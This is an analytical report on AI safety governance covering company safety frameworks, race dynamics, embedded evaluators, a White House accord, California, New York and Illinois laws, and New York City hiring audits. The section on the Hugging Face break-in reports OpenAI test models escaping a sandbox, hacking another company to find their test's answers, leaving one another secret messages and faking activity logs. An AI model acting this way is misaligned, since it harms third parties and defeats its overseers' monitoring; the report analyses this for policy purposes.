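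A company's framework supplies a trigger and a standard, the first two requirements for an enforceable checkpoint. But the company does the checking itself, only it can stop the model, and it would have to punish itself for a breach, while its rivals aren't bound by the rule at all.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards under such a rule in May 2025. Explaining a later rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the framework led it to build better classifiers than it otherwise would have. But it also says it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and in those cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

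Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it finished one round of tests three days late and left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities out of some tests. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. These changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed them, but a company that answers to an outside inspector usually can't extend a deadline it has just missed.

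### What competition did to the promises

In a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. OpenAI followed in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met these four conditions. Both provisions make one company's carelessness a reason for another to relax its requirements, much as the race argument predicts.

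Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. The third major version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are mostly in the second group, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those on its own.

Anthropic's main reason is a version of the race argument. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

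In the example of developers A and B, A loses money by testing while B ships. Anthropic claims that the public also loses. That could be true of a company that is more careful than the rest. But every developer can say this, and if each one believes it is the careful one, none ever pauses.

The first of Anthropic's three further reasons is that the thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected, which would be as much of a problem for a regulator as for a company. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

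The second reason is that Anthropic had hoped governments would act once models reached dangerous thresholds, but the US government had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead. The third is that some safeguards may be more than any one company can achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

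Anthropic could have kept its pledge on paper by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. It says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That was more honest, but it is still discouraging that the company kept its pledge while the safeguards came at what it called "reasonable costs" and withdrew it before the expensive ones were required.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred flexible responses to binding commitments. But a promise to pause is useful because the company makes it before it knows how much money a pause would cost and is tempted to continue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, writes in *Anthropic Responsible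 Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
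- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it does at least as well.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the case the race argument describes. The second promise resembles the stag hunt, in which each side holds back if it is confident that the other will. That confidence requires evidence about rivals' laboratories, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in. It would prefer that third parties govern all the relevant developers and decide who must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. The absent-oversight view recommends much the same.

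In the meantime, the decision rests with Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer. Every three to six months they approve a Risk Report, in which the company describes its models' dangers and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, must also approve it. An outside reviewer must comment publicly on a report only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request such a review and to approve the choice of reviewer.

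Two weeks before it rewrote its safety policy, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research. On 10 November 2026, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the current policy's threshold for accelerated AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if the company reached a new level without the required safeguards. Under version 3.0, the company must research security, keep thorough logs of its own AI development, test its models' behaviour and report publicly on all of these, but it can choose whether to pause.

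### Whether companies keep the promises they make

Companies change their policies in public, but it is harder to know whether they keep the promises they leave in place. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies, starting in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of weaknesses, to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

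Wang and colleagues took 30 specific actions from the wording of the commitments and scored each of 16 companies 1 or 0 on every action. A company scored 1 only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%.

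| Share of the 30 actions with public evidence | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

(The paper's text gives Adobe 37%, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.)

A company that scored 0 may still have kept its commitment, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may also have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. On the commitment to protect weights, the average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored 0. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each showed evidence for two of the three actions involved, so the need for secrecy can't fully explain the low scores.

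High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of abuse material.

All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which is also how they advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments and shown that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. This fits Rinehart's claim that the market rewards some safety work, but it also suggests that companies do less of the work that customers never see.

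Wang and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the design of the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor them and left many of them vague. For example, it is hard to say what would count as failing to "advance privacy". The scores also don't show how much the companies would have done without the commitments.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily stopped some of their work, which suggests that competition leaves developers some choice.

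According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside systems during internal testing in the summer. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and began to rewrite its safety framework. The 2025 framework required safeguards during development at the Critical level, the one named in eWeek's headline.

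In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported a later, broader halt. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. When someone orders a halt, a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds.

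OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Staff must review a model at two checkpoints, before it moves from research to use inside the company and again before release. But OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, and it also decided when the September pause should end.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because no accident forced it. In his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than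 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

Models already on sale remained available. Two of Amodei's other measures affect deployment more directly. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

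Amodei argues that six weeks is a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Both can be right. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and its rivals have not agreed to wait, so delaying one training run by six weeks need not delay the field by six weeks. The forecast also measures only time. If Anthropic uses the weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the public benefits even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day. Still, the estimate supports the claim in the race argument that is hardest to rebut: a developer acting alone can change its own conduct but has little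 effect on the overall pace.

Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread because rivals want to match them. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. The quick spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is another example, and some laws, including California's and New York's, now require large developers to publish them.

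Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but doubts the strategy. Anthropic has to stay near the front of AI development to have influence, so it encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. If the industry's best practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks, the safety gains don't make up for the faster race. The weakened promises suggest that bad practices can spread in the same way. Six months after Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless, OpenAI did much the same, though there is no evidence that it was copying Anthropic.

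Neither company claims that its own restraint is enough. Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants laws that require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, and that limit how fast AI can speed up its own development. OpenAI says it will help build voluntary standards with or without government support, and will push for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

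### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 both companies also gave outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

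OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's early work at Anthropic shows that such access can let an outsider publicly correct a company's account of itself. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration, which determines whether the company's models count as highly capable.

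But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, since teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. But the redaction also means that readers have to trust METR's judgement, and that the company under examination decides how much of the evidence they see.

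Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but METR has none of the leverage that Koonin attributes to bank supervisors. If METR found that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, it could object inside the company and publish its objection. It would have no power to keep the model off the market, a power the US government used on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

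In terms of the example with A and B, embedded evaluators raise p, the chance that somebody detects a breach, and they raise it most for internal deployment. The penalty F is still the damage from bad publicity. That damage may be considerable for a company that relies on a reputation for safety to attract staff and customers, but close to nothing for a company that doesn't, which can also refuse to admit evaluators.

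### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, which extends some of these practices to more of the industry. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord.

The accord is two pages long, and signatures fill one of them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, the companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep the models from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that the monitoring works. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator should check it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board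 should hear from all of them and make sure the problems get fixed.

As written, the accord improves on the 2023 White House arrangement, which did not assign anyone to check what companies did. It also covers training, so it applies to models before release. But it does not require a company to hold back a model that fails, and it does not define what level of risk counts as failing.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

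The auditor may therefore start work a month before the company must have standards to audit against. The companies can also choose those standards, though they agreed to meet regularly to develop shared ones. The deal sets no deadline for completing an audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may do the work, but her question is fair.

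The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. The pledges are voluntary and, as Mascellino reports, create no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the pledges morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed, however, that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The administration can still pressure a company in other ways, such as through government contracts. Existing consumer law may also help a little, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers. It might have a case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but the law against deception would not apply to a company that openly admitted it had not hired one.

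## State laws that require safety plans and audits from AI developers

California can now fine a developer that breaks its own safety framework. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first law of its kind in the United States. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and then Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which its governor signed on 6 July 2026.

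The three laws turn the voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Unlike the White House accord, they let someone outside the company seek a penalty, though they give no one the power to keep a model off the market.

### What the laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, which are companies that have trained or started training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller companies that train such models have lighter duties, and the clause that sets the fines does not mention these companies.

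A law can require a developer to publish a safety plan without requiring it to follow the plan or to let an outsider check whether it does. The table shows which of these requirements each state adopted.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a plan | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Duty to follow the plan | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
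| Power to block a release | No | No | No |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that only the attorney general can enforce each law, so members of the public cannot sue over a breach.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety plan to explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. A developer can also change its plan at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing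 in the law prohibited this.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. The report can come out with the model, so no one has to review it before the release. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects staff in safety roles who report dangers.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind this design. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence legislators need by having companies disclose their practices and letting officials check them, which depends on that evidence reaching the state. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute,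 a think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

Illinois went further by requiring audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law's whistleblower protections and a registration requirement take effect on 1 January 2027, and the requirements for safety plans and audits follow a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to build their compliance programmes. It also gives auditors time to learn the work.

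The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the final vote, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but may redact trade secrets and security details from both the published report and the copy it sends to the state.

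The audit would help with one weakness of California's law, since someone outside the company would judge whether it had followed its plan. But each developer writes its own plan, so a company with a weak one could pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which may influence what the auditor reports.

From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. Unlike a permit, this registration doesn't require an official to approve anything about the model, and the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

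Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country. A company could avoid the Illinois law only by giving up its customers there, and few would do that to avoid having to publish documents. A state law can therefore cover developers outside the state, at least while it requires little of them.

### What the fines amount to

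California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $42 million a month, so a $1 million fine is about 2.4% of a month's revenue and a $3 million fine is about 7.2%. For a company with revenue of $1 billion a month, those fines are 0.1% and 0.3%.

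Amendments to California's bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The original maximum would have been 24% of a month's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

A fine deters a breach if pF, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size, is larger than the extra profit the developer makes from the breach. That profit may be much more or much less than a month's revenue, so fines that look trivial as percentages may or may not deter.

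Suppose a company would make an extra $5 million by skipping a month of safety tests that its plan requires. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. But if the duty were to publish a risk assessment that took $50,000 of staff time to prepare, the same fine would be enough as long as the company thought it had more than a one-in-twenty chance of paying it. Fines of this size can therefore plausibly enforce inexpensive duties, such as publishing reports, but not an expensive one such as holding back a model.

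The penalty could be larger than it looks because the attorney general can seek a fine for each violation, and SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. A ruling that a company had broken its safety promises might also help other people sue it, or drive away customers if the company markets itself as careful.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own plan

The duty to follow a plan was disputed within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaching its own commitments by releasing the model. Those commitments called for special safeguards at that level.

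OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. That may well be true, but it is an awkward defence because OpenAI chose the wording. SB 53 binds a company to whatever it writes, so precise plans carry more legal risk than vague ones. If attorneys general accept ambiguity as an excuse, developers have a reason to make their plans vaguer with each revision. By early December, no fine or ruling on the complaint had become public.

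In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had published a separate document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

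OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices line up with the rules. But the Midas Project says the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the danger OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with.

This second complaint seems stronger than the first because anybody can check whether a document gives a risk tier, while the February dispute depended on what a sentence meant. If a court agreed with all three allegations and counted each as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

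A small non-profit found the alleged breaches in both cases by reading public documents, so detection was not the obstacle. But a breach costs the company money only if the attorney general sues and wins, so p may be low even when the evidence is public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing in August that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

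### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how it happened. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally prevent hacking and confined the models to an isolated test environment. The models escaped onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and broke in to find them. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

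SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, an official in that office, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single event.
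- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to draw out such behaviour.

There were no reports of injuries or damage on the scale of a billion dollars, which rules out the first three. The fourth is less clear than Snow's answer suggests. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to make models hack. KQED nevertheless reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

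Snow also spoke before the most relevant evidence came out in late August, when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local, METR found that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring, so the state could have argued that the incident was reportable. It would also have had to show that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

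Legislators deliberately narrowed the definition. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The San Francisco Public Press contrasted this with New York's original bill, which required reports even when serious harm was only possible. New York later amended its bill too. Illinois shortened the deadline to 72 hours but used the same four categories, so its law would probably not have required a report either.

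The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It has a point, since an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one. But a company losing control of models that then attack another company is not a trivial incident. If SB 53 is meant to give legislators evidence before a disaster, they need to hear about near misses like this. Ziosi and her co-authors list better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to fix.

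The public learned the details from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. The investigators could examine only 18 days, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

### Why a checkpoint at release comes too late

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to a third party. OpenAI said that the models in the attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released. The law did not yet require OpenAI to publish a report on the unreleased model.

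A much stricter rule at the point of release would not have prevented the break-in. If California had required a permit for every new model, similar to drug approval, OpenAI would have had to measure how well its model could hack, and the break-in happened during such a measurement. More demanding tests before release could make such accidents more common, unless somebody also checks that the tests are safe to run.

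SB 53 requires a large developer's safety plan to cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. But the developer carries out the assessment itself, the office must keep the summary confidential, and the law gives the office no power to reject it.

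A checkpoint for this type of harm would have to come before a company runs dangerous tests or gives a new model free access to its internal network. An outside inspector would check the containment and could refuse to let the work begin. That would be more intrusive than anything in the three laws, and much harder to enforce than a sales permit, because outsiders rarely see internal deployment. The attack on Hugging Face came to light partly because the victim noticed it.

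### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta turned to older and broader laws. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in San Francisco on 16 November.

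Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The news reports of the suit do not mention a separate claim under SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has yet tested these claims.

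The suit seeks orders that would make OpenAI stop the practices and remove the alleged nuisance. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. The total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Eighty incidents, counted once for each entity, would come to $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for one breach of SB 53. If the court instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation, each entity would owe $2.5 billion.

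OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to its stronger safeguards. The company is right that its rivals have had similar trouble, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems. But this is a better argument for suing more companies, or for a rule that covers all of them, than for leaving OpenAI alone.

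Unlike SB 53, a court order could make a developer change how it tests unreleased models, so California had some power to act even without a special law. But the suit came about four months after the attack, and a judge may take much longer to decide it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A lawsuit can punish a past failure and perhaps prevent the next one, but it is too slow to serve as a checkpoint for any particular model.

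### The push for stronger state laws

In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve security throughout development.

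OpenAI's proposal may reflect what it learned from its own incidents, since it addresses the gap that its models had just exposed. A company that merely wanted good publicity could have asked for something vaguer. Another possibility is that the rules would protect OpenAI from competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, interviewed Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems. Kimura said that the cost of extra staff, monitoring and review could form a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made the same point in 2025, when it told the governor that large firms could absorb compliance costs and young ones often could not.

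Kimura thinks both readings can be true, and the example of developers A and B suggests why. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer in that position benefits if its rivals face the same costs and delays, whether its motive is safety or profit. The threat to start-ups depends on the revenue threshold. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so rules with the same threshold would burden OpenAI's large rivals but not small companies. The threat would become serious if the state lowered the threshold.

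California had earlier considered a tougher law, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill and then wrote SB 53 as a compromise, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the incident, because an annual audit might have missed the flaw that let the models out, and a shutdown switch would not have helped until OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

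Newsom has since moved towards the position he rejected. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes an order he issued in September that revived parts of the vetoed bill. He has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law adds an audit requirement like Illinois's to SB 53.

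On 18 November, Governor Newsom's administration published recommendations that would go much further, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state, rather than each company, would set minimum safety standards. Independent testing would be mandatory during training and development as well as deployment. Officials could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

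Those powers would give California most of what it needs for an enforceable checkpoint before models are released. They are still only proposals, and because Newsom leaves office in January 2027, the legislature and his successor would have to adopt them. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it, and a stronger state law would face the same limit.

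## New York City's required audits of hiring software

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, while Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028. The city was the first place in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. Hiring should be one of the easier areas in which to make an audit requirement work, because hiring software is much simpler than a frontier model and American regulators have measured discrimination in hiring for decades.

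### What the law requires

The New York City Council's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021) prohibits employers and employment agencies from screening candidates in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Such a tool might score applicants' technical skills or rank applicants by how well their cover letters match a job description. The law covers both hiring and promotion, including early screening and the final choice. It doesn't cover software that looks for people who have not yet applied.

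The employer must publish a summary of the latest audit on its website before using the tool. At least ten business days beforehand, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's lawyers can also ask a court to order an employer to comply, which could stop the use of an unaudited tool. The law applies to every employer hiring for offices in the city, so local competitors face the same duty.

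The law's weak point is its definition of a tool. It covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that word narrowly. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 40% to an interview and 20% to references therefore needs no audit, as long as the score never overrules the other factors. Raising the score's weight to 45% and lowering the interview's to 35% would make an audit mandatory.

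### How the audit measures bias

The audit's main number is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate.

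Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Combining them can reveal gaps that don't appear in the separate ratios. In one of DCWP's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and women have a ratio of 0.82 compared with men. But only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so one more scoring above the median would have raised their ratio to 0.44. Because ratios for small groups are so unstable, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

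Local Law 144 does not ban a tool at any ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and may prompt an investigation, so the tool with a ratio of 0.6 would fall short. But DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its official guide for employers, explains that Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions" whatever the audit finds. An employer complies with it by publishing the result and notifying the candidates, though it may still be breaking other laws against discrimination.

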